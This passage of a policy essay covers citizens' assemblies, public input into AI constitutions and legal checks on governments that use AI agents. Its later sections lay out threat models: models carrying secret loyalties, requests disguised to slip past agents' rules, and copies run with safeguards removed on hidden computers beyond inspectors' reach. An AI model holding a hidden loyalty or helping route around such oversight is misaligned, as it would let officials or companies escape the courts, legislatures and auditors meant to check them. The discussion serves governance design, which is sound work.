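In a simple lottery for 100 seats, a group that makes up 20% of the population gets 20 seats on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4. The group gets between 16 and 24 seats about three times in four, and fewer than 12 or more than 28 about one time in thirty. A group that makes up 1% of the population has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting no seats.

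Stratification removes this luck for any characteristic the organiser lists. With a quota, the 20% group gets exactly 20 seats and the 1% group gets one. One member can tell the other 99 what they have overlooked but can't win a vote. An organiser might therefore give a small group with a lot at stake several seats, even though the assembly would no longer match the census.

Quotas also correct for some people being keener to take part than others, but again only for characteristics on the list. Suppose 30% of people follow AI closely, and 10% of them accept the invitation, compared with only 2% of everybody else. People who follow AI closely will then make up 68% of the volunteers. Quotas for age and region may hardly change this, so an assembly on AI probably also needs a quota for interest in AI.

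Quotas can be unfair to individual volunteers, because someone with a common combination of characteristics may have a far lower chance of a seat than someone with a rare one. In 2021, Bailey Flanigan and colleagues published an algorithm that chooses at random among panels that meet the quotas, with the odds set to make the lowest individual chance as high as possible. They say in the abstract, quoted by The Living Library, that this puts sortition (filling public bodies by lottery) "on firmer foundations".

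Luck affects votes too. If 52% of the population would support a ban after hearing the evidence, a random assembly of 100 people would still have about a 31% chance of producing a majority against it. If a ban needed 60 votes to pass, one that exactly half of the population would support would pass only about 3% of the time. So an assembly with binding powers should need a clear majority to change the existing rules.

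### From advice to law

British Columbia gave a citizens' assembly an unusual amount of power over a law. In 2004, the Canadian province chose 160 citizens by lottery, two from each of its 79 electoral districts plus two Indigenous members, and asked them whether to change how it elects its legislature. The government had promised to hold a referendum on any new system they recommended. After almost a year, they voted 146 to 7 for a form of proportional representation. In the May 2005 referendum, 57.7% of voters supported the proposal, including a majority in 77 of the 79 districts, but it failed because the government had set a threshold of 60%. Support fell to 39% in a second referendum in 2009.

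The promise stopped politicians from ignoring the recommendation, but they had already chosen the threshold. Larkspur, the hypothetical company with the hacking model, could likewise defeat an assembly by promising to obey any decision that 90% of the members supported.

Ireland can change its constitution only by referendum, so a constitutional change that an assembly recommends takes effect only if the government puts it to voters and they approve it. A convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair recommended same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in 2015. An assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban the next year.

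Voters have also rejected some proposals. In 2015, 73% voted against the convention's proposal to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates. In 2024, 68% and 74% voted against two amendments on family and care, after the government had changed the wording that a later assembly proposed. Of the six Irish referendums that grew out of these bodies' work up to 2024, three passed. But this 50% pass rate is a poor measure of the bodies' influence, because it leaves out recommendations that governments never put to voters and gives the minimum age for presidents the same weight as abortion.

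Such counts diverged widely in France. After the "yellow vest" protests, President Emmanuel Macron convened 150 citizens to propose ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions. He promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly as regulations. They made 149 proposals in June 2020, and he rejected three almost immediately. The government claimed to have adopted most of the proposals, wholly or partly. In 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre counted only those adopted intact and found about 10%.

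Much of the gap comes from proposals that the government weakened. The members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law parliament passed in 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours. The government could count this proposal as partly adopted, but not as adopted intact. The members rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10. They couldn't take Macron to court over his promise, which is probably the main lesson for AI companies that offer to listen.

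Permanent assemblies haven't solved this problem either. In Brussels, 45 residents drawn by lottery sit with 15 members of the regional parliament, according to Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026). The proposals are often not binding, and most of the advocates its reporter interviewed consider this an advantage, because they want to give people a stronger voice in the political system without dismantling it. Non-binding proposals are reasonable for waste collection, the subject of the assembly she attended, but less reassuring when the purpose is to stop a leader who doesn't want to follow them.

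New Hampshire's lottery panel on housing has the same limit. Its 56 members met for three days in 2026 and agreed on six proposals, each with at least 70% support, but twelve legislators will decide which proposals become bills. Wilkinson, in *When a Lottery Beat the Legislature*, is impressed that the panel found more agreement in three days than the legislature had in years. But agreement is easier when members don't have to fund what they propose.

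The closest precedent for a dangerous technology is a review board of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, whom the city appointed rather than chose by lottery. In 1976, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which splices genes from one species into another, and the mayor feared a plague. The board included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, it let the research go ahead under safeguards much like those that scientists had recommended a year earlier, as Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) recounts. Cambridge made the safeguards law in 1977, so a laboratory that ignored them could not legally operate there. Observer credits these clear rules with attracting the biotechnology industry, though having Harvard and MIT in the city must have helped.

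### What developers have tried

No frontier developer has bound itself to an assembly's decision. In the best-documented experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to help write a "constitution", a list of principles that a developer trains a model to follow. The participants used Polis, an online tool where people write short statements and vote on each other's without replying. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. The researchers merged duplicates, kept statements with broad support, and reworded them as principles. About half the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution.

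The researchers then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The first showed less bias across nine social categories on a test of stereotypes, and did about as well in language and mathematics. Noema treats this as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. The result is encouraging, but a test of stereotypes doesn't measure whether a model would help an executive spy on his opponents.

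Anthropic chose only one clause from this work to add to its released models. The clause encouraged respect for disability rights. According to Noema, the company again relied on a small internal team, a few outside experts and the model itself for the new constitution it published in January 2026.

| Process | Who took part | What they did | Effect on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Wrote and rated principles online | Less bias in a research model, and one clause in released models |
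| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | Ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants | Built prototypes for collecting the public's views | None reported |
| Meta's forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | Over 1,000 people each time, from several countries | Discussed chatbots in small online groups | None reported |
| OpenAI's Collective Alignment survey, 2025 | Over 1,000 people worldwide | Judged sample answers, which OpenAI compared with its rules for models | OpenAI changed some of its rules |

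OpenAI gave each of the ten teams $100,000. Hélène Landemore, who wrote the Noema essay, advised the programme and says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

Several newer efforts address governments rather than developers. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, lists an assembly on AI in Snohomish, panels in Utah and a state programme called Engaged California. He also says that the forums he helped to build at Meta with Stanford University have grown into a consortium of several companies. He would have the public set values and priorities while experts work out the technical details, but would leave matters "beyond public view", such as national security, to experts. That exception is a problem for anyone worried about concentrated misuse, because the decisions that worry them are often about armies, police and surveillance.

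DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* reports Chwalisz's objections to consultations run by AI companies. The companies choose the questions, often leaving out the most important ones, and don't have to act on the answers. The consultations also use narrow samples, some of which exclude people who know little about AI. Chwalisz still considers these experiments useful building blocks, but asks whether a process that a company commissions can ever be real oversight of that company. It's hard to see how it could be if the company can choose the question and ignore the answer.

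### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose that a citizens' assembly help decide how fast companies develop frontier AI. The assembly would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both developers and governments. Landemore and Tang think that companies and countries would slow down together if each could trust the others to do the same, which requires verification and a witness they all find credible.

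Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, which could provide the verification. But Landemore and Tang object that evaluators who are engaged by developers and apply the developers' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. An assembly that answers to none of these companies or governments might reassure them. In this design, the companies are bound by the assurance that their rivals are slowing down too. Landemore and Tang think this can work without coercion or a single world power.

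In an essay in Noema a month earlier, Landemore explains in more detail how a global assembly could come about. She would begin with a consultation through the most popular AI chatbots, which could produce a draft constitution for AI within months. People from around the world would then discuss and revise the draft online in real time, with AI facilitators. National and local assemblies would follow, with referendums if possible. Finally, a global assembly convened by the United Nations could ratify, amend or replace the text.

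Such a constitution would be binding like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners would cite it, and anyone who flouted it would damage their reputation. Landemore adds that countries and companies that refuse to take part should lose diplomatic credibility and access to joint safety research and preferential deals for chips and computing power. If the decisions of the assembly on the pace of AI development had the same force, a developer that refused to slow down would face these penalties, but nobody could order it to stop.

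The penalties would work best against those who need help. The developer with the most chips could manage without a preferential deal, and a government that controls the chip supply would have to agree to punish its own companies. The Universal Declaration is also a discouraging precedent for anything urgent, because the UN adopted it in 1948 and the two treaties that made most of its principles legally binding took effect only in 1976.

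For now, campaigners are asking for less than binding power. In March 2025, Tech Policy Press described a permanent global citizens' assembly that organisers were setting up, though its first subject would be climate. The Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to bring such deliberation into international AI governance. Its report, as quoted by the Social Science Research Council, asks leaders to create spaces where they would "hear, consider and engage with" the results. This wouldn't oblige leaders to act on them.

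### A council that chooses constitutions

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council, which would rely on the US government's purchasing power. A lottery would select a representative group of 100 people from across the country for two-year terms. After three months of briefing on AI, they would choose three constitutions from a pool rather than write their own. AI companies and research organisations could submit constitutions to the pool, and so could any member of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures.

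The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that tests AI, would check each candidate constitution for serious gaps and evaluate how models trained on it behaved. The three constitutions would normally last two years. If advances in AI made one inadequate, CAISI could reconvene the council and suggest amendments.

To win federal contracts, a developer would have to train the models it sold to the government on one of the three. It could legally refuse, but Frazier expects few developers to give up such lucrative business. Frazier also thinks that large companies and non-profits would come to prefer models that meet the same standard.

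This is a much firmer obligation than Macron's promise, because a company that refuses immediately loses money. The loss might not be large enough to make it comply, though. If Larkspur made $20 billion a year in profit and $1 billion of it came from federal contracts, refusing would cost it 5% of its profit. Frazier also leaves developers free to offer models trained to other standards. Larkspur could sell the government a model that refuses to spy on politicians while its chief executive used another model to spy on them. To prevent this, the condition would have to cover every model the company trains, including those it never sells.

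The council could do more against misuse by the government itself. Suppose a president wanted military AI to obey him personally. If all three constitutions required models to refuse unlawful orders, the army couldn't buy a model without that rule. But CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose secretary the president can dismiss, and Frazier gives it a large part in preparing the briefing, vetting the candidates and reconvening the council. Congress would need to put the purchasing requirement into law and give at least the briefing to a more independent body. Otherwise the president could drop the requirement or influence which texts the members considered safe.

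### When AI runs the discussion

Deliberation doesn't scale easily, because people can only listen to so many others in a weekend. Landemore's fast consultation depends on AI to overcome this limit. Noema reports that Anthropic used AI to interview nearly 81,000 Claude users from 159 countries in one week. An interview collects views but doesn't expose people to opposing arguments, so researchers have also tried using AI to help people reach agreement.

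The best-known attempt is the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. It works in rounds:

1. About five people each write their opinion on a question, such as whether the voting age should fall to 16.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept.
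3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system selects the winner of this simulated election.
4. The participants criticise the winning statement in writing, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms.
5. The participants vote on the revised statements.

More than 5,000 people in the UK took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups also rose by about eight percentage points afterwards. The researchers found similar effects in an online assembly of 200 people selected to represent the UK. They also found that the revised statements gave dissenters' criticisms more weight than a proportional share, which partly addresses the concern that such a system would average out minority views.

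These are useful results, but 56% is a modest majority, and the human mediators were ordinary participants rather than professional facilitators. The system also doesn't check facts, so it could help people agree on something false.

Others have used AI in larger discussions. The Loop's *Rethinking global governance with AI and deliberation* reports that a Stanford platform used AI to help moderate discussions among hundreds of participants, including in Taiwan's citizen forums on governing AI. Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that AI can expand assemblies to tens of thousands of people while keeping small-group discussion, which would make them more representative than assemblies of tens or hundreds.

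That follows only if the organiser still chooses participants by lottery. In the earlier example, 68% of the volunteers followed AI closely, compared with 30% of the public. Recruiting 100,000 such volunteers would give a very precise estimate of what volunteers think, but a stratified assembly of 100 would probably come closer to what the public thinks, even though its estimate would be less precise.

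Whoever owns the AI tool also has some power over the result. If Larkspur's model summarised what 50,000 citizens thought of Larkspur, it could leave out their demand to stop a sale, and the participants would vote on drafts that never mentioned it. This could happen without anybody intending it. Noema cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 frontier models with people in 88 countries and found that the models often held more extreme values than the average respondent. Some of the models were more secular or individualist than any society.

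Using models from several developers would make one company's bias easier to notice, though Landemore admits that a few companies would still control all of them. An open model that the organiser runs on its own computers would be safer. Members should also be able to read a random sample of the original comments and put their own wording to a vote. These precautions are worth the effort because people need to be able to trust a binding decision.

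Some people want to replace the participants with AI simulations. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes a critique of such simulations by Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels. The Habermas Machine already simulates a vote at each round, but real people then accept or reject the result. Without that last step, the group would have no control rights, because whoever configured the simulation would have made the decision.

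### Assemblies and standing bodies

An assembly takes months to organise and ends with a vote. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* concludes that assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and later to judging whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which needs specialists, speed and sometimes secrecy. Officials have to respond to an emergency, but an assembly can decide in advance what they may do.

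For a company like Larkspur, the work might divide as follows:

| Decision | Who should make it |
|---|---|
| Which orders must a model refuse, whoever gives them? | An assembly, every two years |
| Which sales and uses need outside consent? | An assembly, as a fixed list |
| Does this particular sale fall on the list, and may it go ahead? | A standing body with staff and access to documents |
| Has a new model crossed a danger threshold? | A standing technical body, using limits an assembly has approved |
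| How should the company respond to an attack tonight? | Duty officers, within limits an assembly has set, reporting to the standing body |
| Did the company or the standing body abuse its powers? | A new assembly, with the right to see the records |

Each assembly could use help from a standing body, and citizens seem to recognise this. When Canada held assemblies on digital policy, members recommended a new regulator and an ombudsperson's office. The nine-person body that held Larkspur's golden share in the previous section could do the same kind of continuous work. Three of its members would be chosen by lottery but would serve long enough to learn how the company operates.

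Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. Its 24 members are drawn by lottery from former assembly members. The council chooses subjects, convenes temporary assemblies and follows up on what parliament does with their recommendations. Parliament can reject the recommendations, but the council can convene an assembly without parliament asking for one. AI governance could copy this arrangement, and an AI company's critics would benefit from a similar right to convene an assembly without the company's request.

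A standing council would also partly address a criticism in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, which argues that researchers focus too much on lotteries and deliberation, and too little on the enduring publics that shape collective behaviour. British Columbia's assembly had dissolved by the time voters rejected its proposal. Parties, unions and newspapers last longer and can put pressure on a government that ignores a recommendation. An assembly on AI would need allies like these even if a law made its decisions binding.

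Binding decisions also need an expiry date, because assemblies can be wrong about a technology that changes quickly. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* imagines a global assembly on the environment in the early 1970s concluding that air pollution mattered and climate change could wait. People might have cited that conclusion for decades as a reason not to act on climate change. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a decision could bind for two years, or until a model passed a particular test. The decision should stay in force until the next assembly has voted, so that a company can't escape it by delaying the lottery.

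Until a legislature gives an assembly these powers, Larkspur could create them by writing them into its charter and a contract with the standing body. The contract would have to let the standing body sue if Larkspur broke a rule or refused to hold a lottery, and set aside enough money in advance for the standing body to win the case.

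## How could legislatures, courts and auditors check a government that uses advanced AI?

A contract can bind a company like Larkspur because a court will enforce it, using the police if necessary. Enforcing the law against a government is harder because the police answer to the people who may have broken it.

Suing a government afterwards is also harder than suing a company. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, list some reasons: immunities protect many officials, public money often pays their damages, a president may pardon them, and the state can outspend almost anybody in court. Free societies therefore try to stop officials before they act, through injunctions, oaths, rules about who may hold office, and requirements that more than one branch agree to a decision. Most proposals for checking a government with advanced AI extend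 these older tools.

### Hours against months

On 8 April 1952, President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him on 2 June, 55 days later, which is extremely fast for a constitutional case. If a government had 1,000 AI agents that could each go through one citizen's tax and phone records in an hour, they could get through 1.3 million people's records in 55 days. A court could order the government to delete the files, but it couldn't rerun an election held in the meantime or make officials forget what they had read.

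Legislatures are usually even slower, because a committee has to hear about the abuse and call witnesses before the legislature can pass a law, which the president may veto. In *Liberty by Design*, a book about governing with AI, Fisher (2025) warns that during a month's delay an automated executive could carry out subversion that would once have taken years.

The executive also has more people. In the United States it employs about two million civilians, while the legislative branch employs roughly 30,000 people, and Fisher expects AI to multiply this imbalance. For courts, the problem is that the standards for judicial review, for delegating power and for giving reasons are still tied to human officials, as Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) point out in *The Digital Gorilla*. If a judge asks why the tax agency chose a particular person, a model can write a convincing explanation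 that has little to do with how it chose.

Faster procedures would help. Many American judges already approve search warrants by phone or online at night, and a court could keep a judge on call to suspend an AI operation within hours. But no legislature will debate as fast as software runs, so it's more realistic to make the software's continued use depend on legislative approval. For example, the authority to run a surveillance programme could expire by law after 14 days unless the legislature renews it, so the programme would stop if the legislature didn't act in time.

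### Giving the overseers strong AI

Fisher would guarantee every member of Congress access to AI as strong as the executive's best, and give Congress as a whole as much computing power as the executive has. Congress would also have automated inspectors that read everything the executive's AI agents receive and write, including the agents' reasoning. They are modelled on the inspectors general whom the Inspector General Act of 1978 placed inside federal agencies with a duty to report to Congress. Congress let the executive hire those inspectors because it had no means of managing them itself. Automated inspectors would need much less managing, and both branches could vet them.

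Giving overseers as much computing power as the government is a somewhat arbitrary target. Checking a surveillance order takes far less work than carrying out the surveillance, so an overseer could often manage with less. But it needs access to the records. Without the AI agents' logs, even a committee with the best model in the world could only guess at what the agents had done.

Overseers also need a way to act on the abuses they find. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department whose AI system correctly identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings. An automated inspector's warning should therefore trigger a definite response, such as a court hearing within a day. Fisher also wants Congress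 to be able to cut off payment for the executive's AI computing very quickly. That would be a powerful threat, but Congress would hesitate to use it if the same AI agents also paid pensions, so it would need to be able to suspend one programme at a time.

Courts and auditors need similar access. Journalists are a harder case, because a newspaper shouldn't have a model that can break into any network. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best AI widely when that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies such as Congress and auditors. For everybody else, Fisher favours open models that are weaker than the government's but good enough to compare a minister's speech with the public accounts. Sharing a supplier is also risky, because a hidden flaw in one company's model could mislead Congress and the president at the same time.

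### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Soldiers must refuse some unlawful orders, even from the president, and civil servants have a similar though less clearly defined right. Both also have a selfish reason to refuse, because they could go to prison for obeying. O'Keefe et al. (2025), in the *Fordham Law Review*, use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to whoever gives them orders and obey the law only when breaking it might get that person into trouble. Replacing officials with such agents would matter at every level of government. American prison officials, for example, may not deliberately ignore a prisoner's serious medical needs, and fear of a lawsuit gives them a reason to comply that an AI agent in the same job would not have.

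Their alternative is law-following AI, which serves its users but refuses unlawful orders and refuses to use unlawful means to carry out lawful ones. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) would apply this requirement to the government's most coercive domestic powers, including surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment. Congress could fund AI agents in these roles only if the agency had first shown, through a specified test, that they follow a core set of laws. The law would treat the agents as "legal actors" with duties but not necessarily any rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds a precedent for this unusual status in Spanish law.

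The hardest question is who decides what the law means. In February 2025, President Donald Trump issued an executive order making his and the attorney general's interpretations of the law binding on executive branch employees. If AI agents had to follow the same rule, a president could make almost any order lawful for them by saying that it was. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that courts might see a law-following requirement as intruding on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. They think there are good arguments against this view but don't consider the matter settled.

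The agent could instead predict what a court would decide. It would then follow judges rather than its boss, but this works badly for new questions, and somebody still has to choose how the agent reads a statute. Participants at the workshop asked whether it should go by the text or the purpose, and worried about laws that legislators never expected anyone to enforce perfectly.

The safest arrangement is probably a short statutory list of things that AI agents must always refuse to do, with settled court rulings binding them on everything else. In doubtful cases, the agent would stop and ask a judge, not the president's lawyers. The delay would be tolerable in a tax investigation, but not for a weapon in combat. As O'Keefe and colleagues note, a weapon that refused to attack a lawful target could endanger the soldiers relying on it.

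Some orders are unlawful only because of the motive behind them. Auditing an opposition politician's taxes may be legal, but choosing her because she is in the opposition is not. O'Keefe et al. suggest that courts could infer an AI agent's intent from its instructions, training and written reasoning, though written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. It would often be simpler to write rules about acts, because nobody would have to establish a motive. For example, a rule could forbid agents to investigate a candidate for office without outside approval.

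### Approval by several officials

For the most dangerous uses, such as breaking into a citizen's phone, the law could require several officials to approve each target. The system would run only after each official had entered a separate digital key. To keep the key-holders independent of each other, the law could give one key each to a judge, a lawyer from the agency and an official chosen by the legislature.

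The United States has had a similar check since 1978. The government needs a special court's approval for most intelligence wiretaps inside the country. In an emergency, the attorney general can start one at once but must apply to the court within seven days. From 1979 to 2012, the court rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 applications. Defenders of the court say that officials withdraw or correct weak applications before a formal refusal, which probably explains part of the low rejection rate.

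But judges can only assess what officials tell them. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. Judges had approved all four applications. AI could help if the people approving an application could use it to search the underlying evidence themselves, and if a lawyer on the target's side used a second model to look for whatever the application left out.

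### Published rules and loyalty audits

A government could publish the rules it trains its models to follow, including whose orders the models obey and who can change the rules. A clause requiring personal obedience to the head of state would then be visible before anyone deployed the model. Some details about military use would have to stay secret, but a legislative committee could read those. Auditors would also need to confirm that the model in use is the one they examined, which they can do by comparing a digital fingerprint of its files with one taken at the audit.

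Published rules can't reveal a model's secret loyalty. Fisher argues that a government can't rule out a secret loyalty even with a complete copy of the model, so it must audit how the developer made the model, including the training data and every change to the process. AI systems could run this audit continuously and, to protect the developer's trade secrets, keep no memory of it if they found nothing wrong.

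That requires an auditor that people already trust. Fisher's solution is a "trust relay". People would vouch for the first model while enough of them still worked on it to notice and report tampering. That model would then help audit its successor, and so on. Several companies would each maintain such a chain and use their models to check one another's, so a hidden loyalty would survive only if all the chains failed at once.

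The chains would be less independent than they sound. AI companies hire each other's staff, train their models on much of the same data and may share a software supplier that a spy could compromise. An audit that finds nothing is also weak evidence if the person who tampered with the model knew the auditors' methods. Cross-checking is still worthwhile because a plotter would have to deceive several organisations instead of one. But the results should go to the legislature and the courts as well as the executive, which might otherwise keep quiet about a model's hidden loyalty if it suited them to do so.

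### People who can report and refuse

As AI replaces government staff, those who remain become more important as witnesses. A technician who sees an unlawful operation needs somewhere to report it outside the executive, permission to show secret documents to cleared legislators and judges, and protection against losing her job or security clearance. Engineers who maintain government models for a private contractor need the same protection. AI agents could also be required to report unlawful requests automatically, so that a refused order would leave a record outside the office that gave it.

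Such protection is weak if the executive controls the office that provides it. The US Office of Special Counsel protects federal employees who report wrongdoing. Trump dismissed its head, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025. Dellinger sued, but dropped the case a month later after an appeals court allowed the dismissal to take effect.

Contracts can also keep any one office from controlling a developer. They could require the government to buy from several companies, stop ministers from ordering secret changes to a model's rules, and require notice to the legislature before any safeguard is removed. In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its contractual limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a risk to the military supply chain. A company can evidently refuse a government's demands, but it may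 suffer serious harm for doing so, and a more compliant competitor can take over the work. Those limits would be much stronger if Congress had written them into law for every supplier.

### One order, followed through

Suppose that six weeks before an election, a president's chief of staff wants prosecutors to charge the opposition leader with something. He tells the tax agency's AI agents to search her finances for any possible offence, and a second agency's agents to read her phone using Larkspur's hacking model. No human official at either agency takes part.

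In the United States, one existing law would come close to covering this order. Since 1998, it has been a crime for the president, his staff and most cabinet members to ask an officer or employee of the tax agency to audit a particular taxpayer, and an employee who receives such a request must report it. But an AI agent isn't an employee, so the chief of staff could argue that the law doesn't cover a request made to one. Congress would be wise to close this gap before anyone tries that argument.

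With the proposed checks in place, the order would meet several obstacles:

| Check | How it would stop the order | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' rules | The agents refuse to investigate a candidate without outside approval | He asks for "all taxpayers" with 12 characteristics that only she has |
| Approval by several officials | The hacking model won't run without a judge's key | He invents evidence that she takes foreign money |
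| The legislature's automated inspectors | They notice a search that matches one person | The agents run on computers that the inspectors can't see |
| Whistleblowers | A technician reports the unlisted computers | She fears prosecution for revealing a secret |
| The courts | A judge halts the operation and excludes the evidence | Nobody tells the opposition leader, so she never sues |
| The legislature | It suspends the programme's funding | The president's party has a majority and looks away |

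If only the first check fails, the chief of staff gets her tax records but not her messages, because the disguised request doesn't provide the judge's key needed to read them. If the judge also believes the false evidence, the agents start reading her phone. The inspectors can then see that the evidence has no source, and their warning leads to a hearing the next day. She loses a day's privacy, and perhaps some secrets about her campaign, but prosecutors can't use what the agents found.

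Running the agents on hidden computers is much more dangerous. A copy of the model outside the official system, with its safeguards removed, could escape the first three checks at once, and the courts and the legislature wouldn't know there was anything to stop. That would leave only people, such as the technician, an auditor who asks why a ministry's electricity bill has doubled, or an engineer at Larkspur who finds that someone has copied the model. So the government should have to keep a register of its AI chips and of every copy of its most capable models, and independent inspectors should be able to visit any data centre without warning. Without the register and inspections, the more elaborate safeguards give an official a reason to work around them.

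### What the law provides in December 2026

Most of the measures that people now cite as AI safety law concern companies:

| Measure | What it does | Whom it constrains |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Companies |
| Illinois SB 315 | Addresses safety at frontier developers | Companies |
| California SB 813 | As introduced, offered some protection from lawsuits to developers whose models an approved private body had certified | Companies, if they choose to take part |
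| California AB 1405 | As introduced, set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct | Auditors |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Let the European Commission demand documents, evaluate models, restrict them and impose fines | Companies |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Six companies, voluntarily |

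The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The European Commission has had its enforcement powers since August 2026 and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. No court can enforce it, and the Associated Press reported that Trump would name the person to oversee it.

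States would struggle to restrain a president through their own laws, because the US Constitution doesn't let them regulate the federal government's operations. Illinois could bar its own police, but not the FBI, from using unlawful AI agents.

Existing rules limit how governments may use AI. The EU's AI Act bans social scoring by public authorities and restricts live facial recognition by the police. It will also require human oversight of many high-risk systems used in policing and the courts, though the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). In the United States, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches applies whether an officer searches in person or uses an AI agent. A White House memorandum from April 2025 also requires federal agencies to test and monitor AI that could seriously affect people's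 rights or safety.

However, these limits are weakest where concentrated misuse would be most dangerous. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The White House memorandum also exempts national security systems and lets agencies waive its requirements. Constitutional law does cover these uses, but it has always depended on officials obeying court orders.

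Most of the measures in the table constrain only companies, but other laws constrain governments too. Rules for companies can also protect the public from governments indirectly. For example, an audit that finds a secret loyalty in a model may keep the army from using it. But 80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power and easier for officials to do so. The Accord carries some of this risk, because a company that wants to keep the overseer happy may find it difficult to refuse the president a favour.

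### When the executive wants the checks gone

One objection to these checks is that a leader who wants to abuse AI will remove them first. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September that he had broken the law, but didn't reinstate them. If a president can dismiss the inspectors, rewrite the models' rules and choose the auditors, the checks work only as long as he tolerates them.

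One reply is to entrench the checks, or make them hard to remove. A statute is harder to change than a presidential memorandum, and a constitution is harder still. The law could also require a two-thirds vote to weaken a safeguard and a 60-day delay before the change takes effect. A determined majority could still weaken the safeguards, but it would have to act in public and give voters, courts and soldiers time to respond.

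The case of the inspectors general suggests that entrenchment needs automatic consequences as well as penalties. Suppose the law said that AI agents lose access to tax records whenever the inspector's post is vacant. A president who dismissed the inspector would then shut off the system he wanted to misuse. This would work only if the agents couldn't run without a key held by someone the president can't dismiss.

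The other reply is to adopt the checks early. Parties that don't know who will win the next election have a reason to limit what the winner can do, and that reason disappears once one of them expects to stay in power. A government that still needs its civil servants and soldiers also has to listen to them. And it's cheaper to build logs and keys into a new system than to add them to one that every ministry already depends on. Fisher's trust relay has the firmest deadline, because it has to begin while people still do enough of the AI development themselves to notice tampering.

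Early rules will contain mistakes, which are harder to correct once the rules are entrenched. It seems sensible to entrench the rules on who must approve, inspect and be informed, and to leave technical details, such as which models count as dangerous, to ordinary laws. Entrenching too many vetoes could also weaken the state. Bullock and colleagues worry about private groups whose AI outgrows the government's, as well as about the state becoming despotic.

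None of these checks would restrain a president whose automated army obeyed him personally, since he could ignore statutes and court rulings and act without the required key. The rule that military AI must refuse unlawful orders, whoever gives them, therefore has to be in place before such an army exists.

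## Can broader control work while companies and countries are racing?

A president who must wait for a judge, a committee and an inspector may face a foreign leader with no such checks. If the checks slow her down and he gets the more capable AI, her country's rules may protect very few people.

Companies have the same problem. Suppose Larkspur, the hypothetical company with the hacking model, lets a citizens' assembly decide whether to start each new training run, and the assembly needs three months. The founder of its competitor, Quillon, makes the same decision alone in an hour. If AI speeds up AI research so much that a given budget buys twice as much AI work every month, Quillon's budget buys eight times as much by the time the assembly votes. Customers, engineers and investors then leave Larkspur for Quillon. The assembly's decisions still bind Larkspur, but Larkspur no longer matters.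 The most capable AI now belongs to a founder whom nobody can overrule, so democratising only one developer has made concentrated misuse more likely.

Racing makes broader control harder for some decisions than for others. A rule against using the model to spy on politicians takes no time away from training, and a second password takes seconds to enter. An army doesn't become much weaker against foreign enemies because its AI refuses to arrest the legislature. A company or country can adopt such rules alone. It's much harder to give the public a say over when to train a model, how far to automate research and when to release a model, because those decisions determine how fast the company or country advances.

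### When racing pays

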